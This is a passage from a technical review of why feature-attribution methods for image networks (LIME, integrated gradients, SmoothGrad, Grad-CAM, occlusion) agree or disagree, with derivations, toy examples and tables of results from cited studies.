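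*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) compares LIME with multiscale masking on networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Multiscale masking is a form of occlusion that centres black squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide on each pixel in turn and averages the three drops in output. Re Depaolini and Hasson applied both methods to the average prediction of 60 networks, and the two sets of maps had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6.

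Both of these are perturbation methods, yet they agreed much less than LIME and KernelSHAP did on the PASCAL segments. One likely reason is the difference in units, because masking can give neighbouring pixels different scores, while LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. The surrogate model also explained only 60% to 70% of the variance in the predictions for altered images. The networks and images differed too, so we can't attribute the gap between 0.9 and 0.5 to the units alone.

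*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.96 between integrated gradients and gradient times input for models that use brain scans. Correlations between vanilla gradient and integrated gradients ranged from near zero down to −0.35. This is the same split as on COMPAS, but brain scans are very different from photographs. The paper treats the high correlation as consistency between two related methods, not as evidence that either is right.

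*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) visually compares methods on networks that detect malaria parasites in blood cells. On EfficientNet-B0, Grad-CAM and the related method Score-CAM agreed at the centre of the cell, where the parasite was, but differed near the parasite's outer edge. The areas where integrated gradients and SHAP agreed and the areas where they disagreed both looked like salt-and-pepper noise. These SHAP maps had pixel-level detail, so they are not comparable with KernelSHAP maps on superpixels.

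The table lists the comparisons between methods that have a correlation or a verbal summary of one.

| Source | Network and images | Methods | Unit and signs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | ResNet-18, 1,449 photographs | LIME and KernelSHAP | Segments, signs not specified | ρ = 0.90 |
| Krishna and colleagues | ResNet-18, 1,449 photographs | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad | Pixels, signs not specified | ρ = 0.001 |
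| *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* | VGG19, grids of photographs | Gradient and perturbation methods | Input layer | Moderate to strong ρ |
| Re Depaolini and Hasson | 60 networks averaged, a small sample of AI-generated images | LIME and multiscale masking | Superpixels against pixels, signs apparently kept | r ≈ 0.5 to 0.6 |
| *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* | Models for brain MRI | Integrated gradients and gradient times input | Magnitudes | r ≥ 0.96 |
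| *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* | Models for brain MRI | Vanilla gradient and integrated gradients | Magnitudes | r as low as −0.35 |

The table has no numerical comparison of LIME with a gradient method on photographs. The values in the last column also can't be ranked against each other, because almost no two rows use the same network, unit and treatment of signs.

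### Similar scores do not mean similar maps

Some recent studies run LIME and gradient methods on the same network and score each map against an outline of the object, rather than correlating the maps with each other. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, did this for a ResNet-18 that recognises melanoma, using 500 photographs of skin lesions. The score was the overlap between the highlighted area and the lesion, combined over 19 thresholds for what counts as highlighted.

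Grad-CAM scored 0.115 on average and a smoothed version of integrated gradients scored 0.117, with no significant difference between them. But on small lesions Grad-CAM scored lower, 0.046 to 0.083, and on large ones it scored higher, 0.171 to 0.149. The two methods' maps must therefore often have been quite different, despite the similar averages.

LIME's overlap with the lesion was 0.1565 at each of the three thresholds Aksoy lists separately, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. This suggests that the maps had only two values, one for selected superpixels and one for the rest. Aksoy attributes the constant overlap to LIME's use of superpixels, but superpixels with different coefficients would drop out of the highlighted area at different thresholds. The combined score also fits a two-valued map, because 0.1565 times the threshold range of 0.9 is 0.1409, the value reported for LIME. Correlating such a map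 with a full gradient ranking would mostly measure the effect of ties.

Nishankar and colleagues tested LIME, RISE and occlusion alongside six gradient methods and two versions of Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. Vanilla gradient and RISE each placed their highest-ranked pixel inside a box around the object in 82% of images. However, the box covers 59% of the image on average, so the two methods' top pixels can both be inside it and still be far apart.

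### One method on six architectures

In another experiment, Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the attribution method the same and changed the network. They used six pretrained backbones: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, which is a ResNet trained without labels. They left the backbones unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to predict authenticity ratings that 25 people had given to 1,367 AI-generated images. They repeated this ten times per backbone with different random starting points and data splits, then compared the attribution maps for 138 test images.

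The ten versions of each architecture usually produced similar maps. For Grad-CAM, the average correlation between versions was 0.99 for four architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME, it was between 0.76 and 0.88. The high Grad-CAM values are not very surprising, since the frozen backbone gave all ten versions the same feature maps to combine. Retraining the whole network might change the maps much more.

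Even these similar maps differed in their highest-ranked pixels. For EfficientNetB3, Re Depaolini and Hasson took the top 5% of pixels in two Grad-CAM maps and divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The average was 0.46, which corresponds to a top-k overlap of about 0.63. So retraining only the final part of the network replaced more than a third of the top pixels, even though the method, image and backbone were unchanged. An overlap of 0.6 between two methods on such a network is therefore not a clear sign that they conflict.

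Agreement between architectures was much lower. With Grad-CAM, the correlations were low to moderate and tended to be positive among ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, while the two VGG networks gave different maps. With multiscale masking, the average correlations were close to zero except between VGG16 and VGG19 (0.35). LIME also gave low correlations, again highest between the two VGG networks. The correlations varied widely across images, and for some images the masking maps of different architectures correlated above 0.5.

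Different architectures may use different parts of the image, so low agreement between them isn't necessarily a fault of the attribution method. There is some evidence for this in the VGG networks. People's ratings of authenticity correlated strongly with their ratings of image quality (0.84), so a network can predict authenticity fairly well just by detecting quality. After the part of the ratings explained by quality was removed, the VGG networks' predictions correlated with authenticity at only 0.01 and 0.03, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four networks. If the VGG networks relied on quality and the others partly on something else, correct attribution maps for the two groups would differ.

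When two methods disagree about the same image on the same network, this explanation doesn't apply. The disagreement must come from what the methods measure, how they are set up and how noisy they are. The results of Re Depaolini and Hasson are therefore not evidence for or against agreement between gradient and perturbation methods, but they are a reason not to expect a correlation measured on ResNet-18 to hold for VGG19 or EfficientNet.

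Nishankar and colleagues give another reason for that caution. They ranked attribution methods by how well the methods located objects on each of eight networks, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer. These figures compare rankings of methods, not of pixels, so they don't directly measure whether two maps agree, but they suggest that methods behave differently on different architectures.

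Grad-CAM's higher agreement between architectures is hard to interpret because its maps are smooth. Masking with a 3-pixel square produces fine differences between neighbouring pixels that Grad-CAM's coarse grid can't show. These differences lower the correlation between two maps even when both highlight the same region. Re Depaolini and Hasson mention both the smoothness and the fine detail as possible influences on their results.

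Their procedure probably increased the difference. They averaged ten Grad-CAM maps per architecture before comparing architectures, which removes noise, but used only one masking map per architecture. Masking every pixel at three sizes takes 150,528 network runs for one image, so computing ten maps per architecture would have been very slow. The Grad-CAM maps also come from grids of different sizes, 14 by 14 in the VGG networks and 7 by 7 in ResNet152, which may partly explain why the VGG networks agree poorly with the rest.

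LIME's low correlations are harder to attribute to fine detail. Its superpixels depend only on the image, so all six architectures scored the same segments, at most 150 per image. But LIME has its own source of noise, since its surrogate models explained only about 44% to 60% of the variance in the networks' predictions, depending on the architecture. Averaging the masking maps over ten trained versions and over a 7 by 7 grid would show how much of the gap between Grad-CAM and masking comes from resolution and noise.

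## Why do some gradient methods agree with each other?

Gradient methods agree when they take derivatives at similar images and treat the pixel values in the same way. On the COMPAS data, for example, vanilla gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other, although all four methods use derivatives. The same split occurs even in a linear model.

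### Two groups in a linear model

Suppose a model computes the score

f(x) = b + Σ_i w_i x_i,

with one weight w_i per pixel and a constant b. The derivative with respect to pixel i is w_i for every image, so vanilla gradient returns the weights. SmoothGrad averages the derivative over noisy copies, but each copy gives w_i again, so SmoothGrad also returns the weights, whatever the noise level.

Integrated gradients averages the same constant along the path from the baseline x′ and multiplies it by the change in the pixel, which gives w_i(x_i − x′_i). Occlusion replaces x_i with x′_i. All the other terms of the sum stay the same, so the drop in score is

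w_i x_i − w_i x′_i = w_i(x_i − x′_i).

For a linear model with weights w_i, gradient times input gives w_i x_i, which equals w_i(x_i − x′_i) when the baseline x′ is zero. LIME and KernelSHAP also return w_i(x_i − x′_i) if each pixel is its own unit and there is no ridge penalty, because the score is then a linear function of which pixels are kept and which are replaced by their baseline values.

In a linear model, vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion measure contribution. Occlusion gives the same scores as integrated gradients, even though it is a perturbation method. VarGrad belongs to neither group because it gives every pixel a score of zero.

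In a linear classifier, the gradient gives the weight that a class attaches to each pixel, so the sensitivity map is the same for every image. Gradient times input gives the evidence in a particular image, so the contribution map changes from image to image. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) illustrates this with handwritten digits. In a picture of a 6, most pixels count against the class "1".

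How much the two groups disagree depends on how the model encodes brightness. If the weights average zero and are unrelated to the pixel values, Pearson's r between w_i and w_i x_i is the mean of x divided by the square root of the mean of x². For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, r is 0.87. Subtracting the average brightness from every pixel and adjusting b to compensate lowers r to 0 without changing any predictions. If the weights are normally distributed and we take the absolute values of both quantities, r is 0.72 in both encodings. Networks for ImageNet usually take centred pixel values, so a signed correlation near zero between vanilla gradient and gradient times input would be unsurprising even for a linear network.

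### Eight methods as one approximation problem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this comparison to non-linear models. They show that eight attribution methods all fit a linear surrogate model g to the network f near an image x₀. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, which is the collection of altered images on which g should match f, and in the loss, which measures how badly it fails to match. Han and colleagues call this local function approximation and write it as

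g* = argmin_g E_ξ[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where ξ is the random noise that alters the image and ℓ is the loss. The weights of the best surrogate g* are the attribution scores.

Some methods use the squared difference between the outputs of f and g as the loss. Others use gradient matching, the squared distance between the gradients of f and g with respect to the noise.

| Method | Altered images | Loss |
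|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradient matching |
| Vanilla gradient | Normal noise added, with σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching |
| C-LIME | Normal noise added | Squared error |
| Integrated gradients | All pixels multiplied by one factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | All pixels multiplied by one factor between a and 1, with a approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
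| LIME | Random features set to zero, exponential kernel | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Squared error |

Theorem 1 of Han and colleagues covers the four gradient methods. A linear surrogate has the same gradient w everywhere, so for SmoothGrad the loss is the average squared distance between w and the network's gradients at the noisy copies of the image. The mean minimizes the average squared distance, so the best w is the mean of those gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. As the noise level σ shrinks to zero, the copies approach the image and the mean becomes the vanilla gradient.

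For integrated gradients, the altered images lie on the line between a black image and the original. Each pixel is multiplied by a factor, and the derivation treats these factors as separate variables, although they all have the same value. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to the factor on pixel i is x_i times the derivative with respect to the pixel. Averaging over the line gives x_i times the average gradient, which is integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. If the factors stay close to 1, the average covers only images close to the original, and the result is gradient times input.

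So SmoothGrad must resemble vanilla gradient when the noise is weak enough, and integrated gradients must resemble gradient times input on a short enough piece of the path. The theorem does not quantify how close each pair is at normal settings, where the noise is 10% to 20% of the brightness range and the path starts at black.

Theorem 2 adds LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the proof for LIME and KernelSHAP follows mostly from the methods' definitions, since both fit a linear model.

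The framework also explains where the factor x_i comes from. In integrated gradients, LIME and the other contribution methods, the surrogate takes the factors or on/off switches as its input rather than the altered pixel values, so its weights are effects per whole pixel, not per unit of brightness. With the altered pixel values as input, integrated gradients would lose its multiplication by the image, and gradient times input would become vanilla gradient. In a linear model, the methods with and without x_i differ only in their units.

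In a non-linear model, changing the units may not be enough to make two methods agree. For example, f(x) = sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so a method that only switches the input on and off measures no effect, although the slope at x = 1 is −π.

Han and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad, vanilla gradient or C-LIME for continuous data because these methods recover the weights of a linear model. This recommendation assumes that the user wants to know the weights. A user who wants to know how much each pixel contributed to a particular image's score needs the weight multiplied by the pixel's distance from the baseline.

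### No free lunch

In a third theorem, Han and colleagues prove that however well a linear surrogate fits the network in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least d(f, G). Here d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any linear model can achieve. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in learning theory. To prove it, they find the input where the surrogate is most wrong and take the line from the image to that input as the second neighbourhood. The surrogate's error at that input is at least d(f, G), because no linear model has a smaller worst-case error.

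It follows that no linear explanation of a non-linear network is good everywhere, and that it makes little sense to ask for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. But the theorem doesn't show that particular methods, such as SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, must conflict on photographs, because the neighbourhood in the proof may consist of inputs that no camera would produce. It also doesn't explain why sensitivity and contribution methods disagree on linear networks, where d(f, G) is zero. They disagree there because their units differ, which is a separate cause from a difference in neighbourhood.

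Sarpong and Commey also trace many disagreements between methods to such choices, including the reference, the path and the distribution of perturbations. Some methods, including Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT, don't fit the framework of Han and colleagues. Maps of absolute values don't fit either, because a surrogate with only positive weights can't match a model with negative ones. This matters for photographs, where researchers often rank pixels by absolute value.

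### Three experiments on tabular data

Han and colleagues tested their theory on two tables of numbers, not on images. The first comes from the World Health Organization and has 2,938 observations of countries with 20 features, such as health spending, from which the models predicted life expectancy. The second has 9,871 applications for home equity credit with 24 features, from which the models predicted whether the applicant would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments. For each table, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, which had three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each.

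The first experiment compared two versions of seven of the methods on 100 predictions. One version came from Captum, a standard software library, and the other from solving the approximation problem directly. The two versions of each method gave very similar scores. Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad formed one cluster. The other contained two gradient methods (integrated gradients and gradient times input) and three perturbation methods (LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion). This is the same split as in the linear model.

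The second experiment used the linear regression, where the true weights are known. Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights times the input. The logistic regression gave similar results.

In the third experiment, Han and colleagues ranked the features with each method, altered the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, and measured how much the prediction changed. Each group of methods did best with its own kind of alteration: the five contribution methods when features were set to zero, and vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad when normal noise was added.

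The clusters are weaker evidence about deep image networks than they may seem. On the life expectancy data, linear regression had a test error of 9.8 × 10⁻⁵, and the networks only reduced it to between 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 8.2 × 10⁻⁵. On the credit data, logistic regression was right in 74% of cases and the networks in 75%. Both datasets apparently had little non-linearity to learn, so the networks may have behaved almost like linear models, for which the two clusters follow from algebra. Han and colleagues also measured distances between scores rather than rank correlations. One of their two measures, the sum of absolute differences, depends on the units, so it would separate sensitivities from contributions even if both ranked the features identically. But the clusters also appeared with cosine distance, which ignores overall scale.

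### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

A gradient method and a perturbation method can also give the same sensitivities. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues proved this for SmoothGrad and C-LIME (Continuous LIME) in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). C-LIME makes copies of the input with normally distributed noise added, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them, without computing a derivative. Unlike LIME, it gives all copies the same weight, has no ridge penalty and doesn't switch features off.

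If both methods use the same normal noise with covariance matrix Σ, their expected scores are identical:

SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where a is a noisy copy of x. The proof uses a result from statistics called Stein's lemma, which is easy to derive for a single input. The slope of the normal density at a is −(a − x)/σ² times the density itself. Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to the density, which gives

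E[f′(a)] = E[f(a)(a − x)]/σ² = cov(a, f(a))/σ².

The left side is the average derivative over noisy copies of the image, which SmoothGrad computes. The right side is a covariance divided by a variance, which is the slope of the least-squares line through the outputs. If the noise is independent across pixels, each pixel's coefficient depends only on its covariance with the output, so the same argument applies to every pixel.

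Agarwal and colleagues checked the result on simulated data with two features, on 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features and on 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features, using small networks with ten units per hidden layer. The scores from SmoothGrad and C-LIME became nearly identical after about 100 noisy copies. SmoothGrad's scores stabilized with fewer copies than C-LIME's, and both methods needed fewer when the noise was weak.

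For images, reaching this agreement would take a very large number of copies. The number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but for C-LIME it also grows in proportion to the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so C-LIME's least-squares fit has no unique solution with fewer than 150,529 copies. SmoothGrad typically uses about 50. Grouping pixels into larger units would make the fit feasible, but the comparison would then be between regions, not pixels.

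Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, takes the theorem to suggest that the distinction between gradient and perturbation methods is, on average, not meaningful. This is right insofar as derivatives and outputs contain the same information about the network when the noise is the same. But the standard versions of LIME and SmoothGrad use different noise. LIME replaces about half of the image in a typical copy, and the theorem doesn't apply to that.

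### A saturated example

A function of three pixels shows how far gradient methods can differ from each other when the model saturates:

f(x) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.2x₃.

The first term stops growing once x₁ and x₂ add up to 1. At the image (1, 0.6, 1), they add up to 1.6, so the term is at its maximum of 1 and the output is 1.2. The baseline is (0, 0, 0).

- **Vanilla gradient.** Small changes to x₁ or x₂ leave their sum above 1, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0.2). Gradient times input gives the same scores.
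- **SmoothGrad.** With independent noise of σ = 0.2 on each pixel, the sum of x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.28. It falls below 1 in about 1.7% of copies, and the derivatives for both pixels are then 1 instead of 0. The scores are about (0.017, 0.017, 0.2).
- **Integrated gradients.** On the line from black, the sum is 1.6α, which reaches 1 at α = 0.625. The derivatives for pixels 1 and 2 are 1 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so they average 0.625. Multiplying by the pixel values gives (0.625, 0.375, 0.2).
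- **Occlusion.** Removing pixel 1 leaves a sum of 0.6, a drop of 0.4. Removing pixel 2 leaves a sum of 1 and changes nothing. The scores are (0.4, 0, 0.2).
- **LIME.** With a kernel so wide that all copies have equal weight, and no ridge penalty, each coefficient is an average drop. Removing pixel 1 costs 0.4 when pixel 2 is present and 1 when it is absent, which averages 0.7. Removing pixel 2 costs 0 or 0.6, which averages 0.3. The scores are (0.7, 0.3, 0.2).

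| Method | Scores | Order of pixels | Rank correlation with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0, 0, 0.2 | 3, then 1 and 2 tied | −0.87 |
| Gradient times input | 0, 0, 0.2 | 3, then 1 and 2 tied | −0.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017, 0.017, 0.2 | 3, then 1 and 2 tied | −0.87 |
| Occlusion | 0.4, 0, 0.2 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 |
| LIME | 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.625, 0.375, 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

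Integrated gradients ranks the pixels in the same order as LIME rather than the gradient, because both methods use images in which the first term isn't saturated. Vanilla gradient uses no such images, and SmoothGrad uses very few. Stronger noise would give SmoothGrad more of them, but σ would have to exceed about 0.5, half of the brightness range, before pixels 1 and 2 ranked above pixel 3. Even then, pixels 1 and 2 would be tied, because the function responds equally to a unit of brightness in either.

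C-LIME with σ = 0.2 would have the same expected scores as SmoothGrad, although C-LIME is a perturbation method. Agreement here depends on how far the altered images are from the original, not on whether the method uses derivatives.

Gradient times input was identical to integrated gradients in the linear model, but here it orders the pixels exactly as vanilla gradient does. The cause is a constant inside the function. We can write min(1, s) as s − ReLU(s − 1), and in a network the −1 would be a bias, a constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum.

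### Why biases separate two gradient methods

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline are identical. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves this from the fact that scaling the input's contrast scales such a network's output by the same factor.

Multiply every pixel by a factor α between 0 and 1. A convolution without biases then gives α times its previous output. ReLU does the same, because max(0, αz) = α max(0, z), and so do max pooling and average pooling. The factor passes through the whole network, so

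F(αx) = αF(x).

The toy network has no biases, so dimming the image doesn't change which ReLUs are active or which position max pooling selects. The gradient is therefore the same at every point on the line from black to the image. With a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies the average of these gradients by x_i, which gives the same result as gradient × input. Both methods therefore gave (0, 6, 0, 0).

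The proof also covers functions for which F(αx) = α^k F(x) with k ≥ 1. For these functions, integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k, so both methods rank the inputs the same way. For example, the product x₁x₂ has k = 2, and at (1, 1) gradient times input gives each input 1 while integrated gradients gives each 1/2.

Other methods also reduce to gradient times input under the same conditions. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites a proof of this for DeepLIFT and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backward through the layers by fixed rules. Such methods may agree on a network because they compute the same formula, in which case their agreement doesn't independently confirm the ranking.

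A bias breaks the identity because it stays the same as the image darkens, while the weighted sum of the pixels shrinks. ReLUs therefore switch on or off along the way. In the saturated example, the unit with the bias of −1 switches on at α = 0.625.

Hesse and colleagues measured the effect in real networks by training three architectures on ImageNet, with and without biases, and comparing gradient times input with integrated gradients. The difference in the table is the mean absolute difference between the two methods' scores, relative to the size of the scores.

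| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 93.8% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 91.12% |

The two methods agreed almost perfectly in networks without biases but differed greatly in networks with them. Hesse and colleagues attribute the small differences in the networks without biases to the numerical approximation of the integral. The percentage differences don't show how much the rankings differed, because multiplying all of one method's scores by the same factor would also produce a large percentage difference. But such a factor can't explain all of the difference, since the two methods visibly highlighted different areas in an example on AlexNet.

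A test with low-contrast images points to the same cause. Reducing the contrast sharply lowered the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet, but not that of the version without biases. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline averages gradients over low-contrast versions of the image, and an ordinary network responds to these differently than to the original.

The identity applies to logits but not to probabilities, because softmax outputs don't scale in proportion to their inputs. It also requires a baseline of zero. With a grey baseline, the toy network's scores under integrated gradients changed to (0, 3, 3, 0). The identity doesn't hold for the standard ResNet-50 either, because its batch normalisation adds constants.

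Removing the biases also does not necessarily bring integrated gradients closer to occlusion or LIME. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) can be built without biases. At (1, 3), integrated gradients and gradient times input both give (1, 0), but occlusion gives (1, 1) and LIME with equal weights gives (0.5, 0.5). The smaller input limits the output all along the line from black, so the gradient for the larger input is zero there, even though setting that input to black would reduce the output to zero.

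### Agreement that comes from the image

Integrated gradients and gradient times input can also produce similar maps because both multiply their derivatives by the same pixel values. This makes the outlines of the picture appear in both maps, a similarity that has little to do with the network.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* tested this by training networks on randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Their maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed a handwritten digit clearly, although many pixels' attributions had changed sign. Someone looking only at the maps could easily have taken them for explanations of a working classifier.

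Multiplying two sets of unrelated derivatives by the same pixel values produces a correlation between the products, as in the random-number test by Sundararajan and Taly. This happens even without black pixels. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the derivatives are normally distributed, the absolute values of the two products have a Pearson correlation of 0.30.

Perturbation methods that replace single pixels with black also show this effect, because they give black pixels a score of zero. The same applies to zero-valued features in tabular data, which may have made the methods in Han and colleagues' larger cluster agree more closely.

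One way to remove the shared factor is to compare the average gradient along the path with the gradient at the image, before either method multiplies by the pixel values. Another is to correlate one method's map from the trained network with the other method's map from a network with random weights, and use the result as a baseline. The two methods agree about the network only to the extent that the correlation between their maps from the trained network exceeds this baseline.

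### How noise hides agreement

Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad give identical attributions in a linear model and clustered together on tabular data, but their attributions can correlate weakly across the pixels of a photograph. A deep network's derivatives fluctuate between nearly identical images. Vanilla gradient uses the derivatives at a single image, while SmoothGrad averages them over many noisy copies of it.

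Suppose each pixel's derivative is the sum of a stable part with a variance of 1 and a fluctuation with a variance of 9 that is independent from copy to copy. The correlation between vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad with 50 copies is then

1/√((1 + 9)(1 + 9/50)) ≈ 0.29,

although both contain the same stable part. Two separate runs of SmoothGrad would correlate at 0.85. If the variance of the fluctuations were 99, the two figures would be 0.06 and 0.34, so SmoothGrad would hardly agree even with itself. Averaging the signed maps over blocks of pixels would restore much of the agreement, provided that the stable part varies slowly across the image and the fluctuations of neighbouring pixels are independent.

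Noise affects some pairs of methods more than others. In a network without biases, integrated gradients and gradient times input use the same gradient, including its noise, so they agree on every pixel even when the maps look speckled. Strides leave regular grid patterns in gradient maps. Averaging in SmoothGrad doesn't remove these patterns, so they can raise SmoothGrad's correlation with vanilla gradient even though they are unrelated to the image.

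The correlation of 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on ResNet-18 therefore has more than one possible explanation. If Krishna and colleagues kept the signs, and the network took centred pixel values with a baseline of zero, the multiplication by the image could explain the near-zero correlation without any noise, as in the linear model. If they used absolute values, the linear model predicts a clearly positive correlation, so either noise or the difference between dimmed and noisy images must have removed it. Recomputing the correlation with and without signs, and again on averaged blocks, would show which explanation is right.

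## Why does LIME give a different ranking?

LIME can rank pixels differently from a gradient method for four reasons. It scores superpixels instead of pixels, it fits those scores using copies of the image with about half of their content replaced, the fill used as the replacement affects the network's output, and LIME uses only a random sample of the possible copies. Any of these can lower the correlation between the two rankings, so a low correlation alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

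### Pixels in a superpixel tie

LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so its map can't reproduce another method's ranking of the pixels within that superpixel. This limits how high its Spearman correlation can be with a map that ranks single pixels.

Let r_i be the rank of pixel i in the pixel map and s_i its rank in the LIME map, where tied pixels share their average rank. Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on the ranks:

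ρ = cov(r, s) / (sd(r) × sd(s)).

Each r_i is the average rank of the pixel's superpixel, r̄_i, plus a deviation from that average. The deviations within a superpixel add up to zero and s is constant there, so they contribute nothing to the covariance. That leaves cov(r, s) = cov(r̄, s), which is at most sd(r̄) × sd(s). Therefore

ρ ≤ sd(r̄) / sd(r) = √B,

where B = var(r̄)/var(r) is the share of the pixel map's rank variance that lies between superpixels. If B is 0.3, rho can't exceed 0.55.

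For example, suppose a gradient method gives the pixels in one superpixel ranks 1, 2 and 5, and those in another ranks 3, 4 and 6, with 6 as the most important. LIME also ranks the second superpixel higher, so its pixel ranks are 2, 2, 2 and 5, 5, 5. Although both methods put the two superpixels in the same order, B is 0.24 and rho is only 0.49.

The ceiling depends on how fine the pixel map's patterns are. If a map of 50,176 pixels were pure speckle, 72 superpixels would capture about 0.14% of its rank variance, and the ceiling would be 0.04. A smooth Grad-CAM map would have a much higher ceiling. Dividing rho by √B removes the effect of the ties, because the result is the correlation between LIME's ranks and the average ranks of the superpixels. For example, if B is 0.3, a rho of 0.4 becomes 0.73.

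The same argument works for Pearson's r, with scores in place of ranks. Re Depaolini and Hasson found correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 between LIME and multiscale masking, so at least 25% to 36% of the variance in a typical masking map must have come from differences between superpixels. The two methods' superpixel-level scores were perfectly correlated if the share was no higher than that, but correlated at only about 0.6 if it was 80%.

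### The same gradients on pixels and superpixels

*SWAG*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, changes the units of a gradient method from pixels to superpixels without changing the gradients. It averages the absolute values from Guided Backpropagation over each superpixel. It starts from about 300 superpixels made with SLIC, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position.

A deletion test compared the maps by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels in 28 steps and recording the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities, so a low score means the probability drops quickly.

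| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation, single pixels | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| SWAG, same gradients averaged over superpixels | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| LIME | 0.105 | 0.125 |
| RISE | 0.116 | 0.124 |

On ResNet50, averaging the gradients over superpixels raised the deletion score by 0.045, most of the 0.051 difference between single-pixel gradients and LIME. Much of LIME's apparent difference from a gradient method in this test could therefore come from its use of superpixels. But two maps with the same deletion score can still rank the regions differently, and a test that deletes pixels one by one in ranked order tends to favour fine-grained maps.

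Averaging over superpixels works better with some gradients than with others. With vanilla gradients, SWAG scored 0.190 on ResNet50, hardly better than with random noise (0.210) and about the same as with a simple edge detector (0.188).

LIME's ranking depends on the boundaries of the superpixels as well as their size. Hartley and colleagues ran LIME with 50 SLIC superpixels based on either the image's colours or the guided gradients. The gradient-based superpixels lowered the deletion score from 0.126 to 0.099 on ResNet50 and from 0.107 to 0.082 on VGG16. Colour boundaries can split a feature that the network uses as a whole, or group it with irrelevant pixels.

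### Most copies are half masked

LIME is meant to describe the network near the original image, but nearly all of its copies of the image are missing about half their superpixels. With the default kernel width of 0.25, these copies still get a weight of about 0.50, compared with 0.98 for a copy missing only a tenth.

A narrower kernel would not solve this, because too few copies would carry much weight. In an image with 72 superpixels and a kernel width of 0.05, a copy that keeps 44 superpixels would get about 2,000 times the weight of one that keeps 36. Only about 40 of 1,000 random copies keep 44 or more, so LIME would in effect fit 72 coefficients to fewer than 72 copies. Removing fewer superpixels from each copy works better. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept each superpixel with probability 0.7.

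Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME computes when it uses very many copies. For a very wide kernel, which gives all copies equal weight, the coefficient of superpixel j is

β_j = 2 (E[f(x) | z_j = 1] − E[f(x)]),

where f(x) is the network's output for a random copy x, and z_j = 1 means that the copy keeps superpixel j. Half of all copies keep it, so this equals the average output with the superpixel minus the average output without it. The averages run over all combinations of the other superpixels. A gradient at the original image contains no information about most of these combinations.

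They applied the result to a simple shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape lies across p superpixels and LIME replaces missing superpixels with black. The detector then outputs 1 only when all p superpixels are present, which happens in 1/2^p of the copies. Among the copies that keep one particular superpixel of the shape, the share is 1/2^(p−1). The formula gives

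β_j = 2 (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1).

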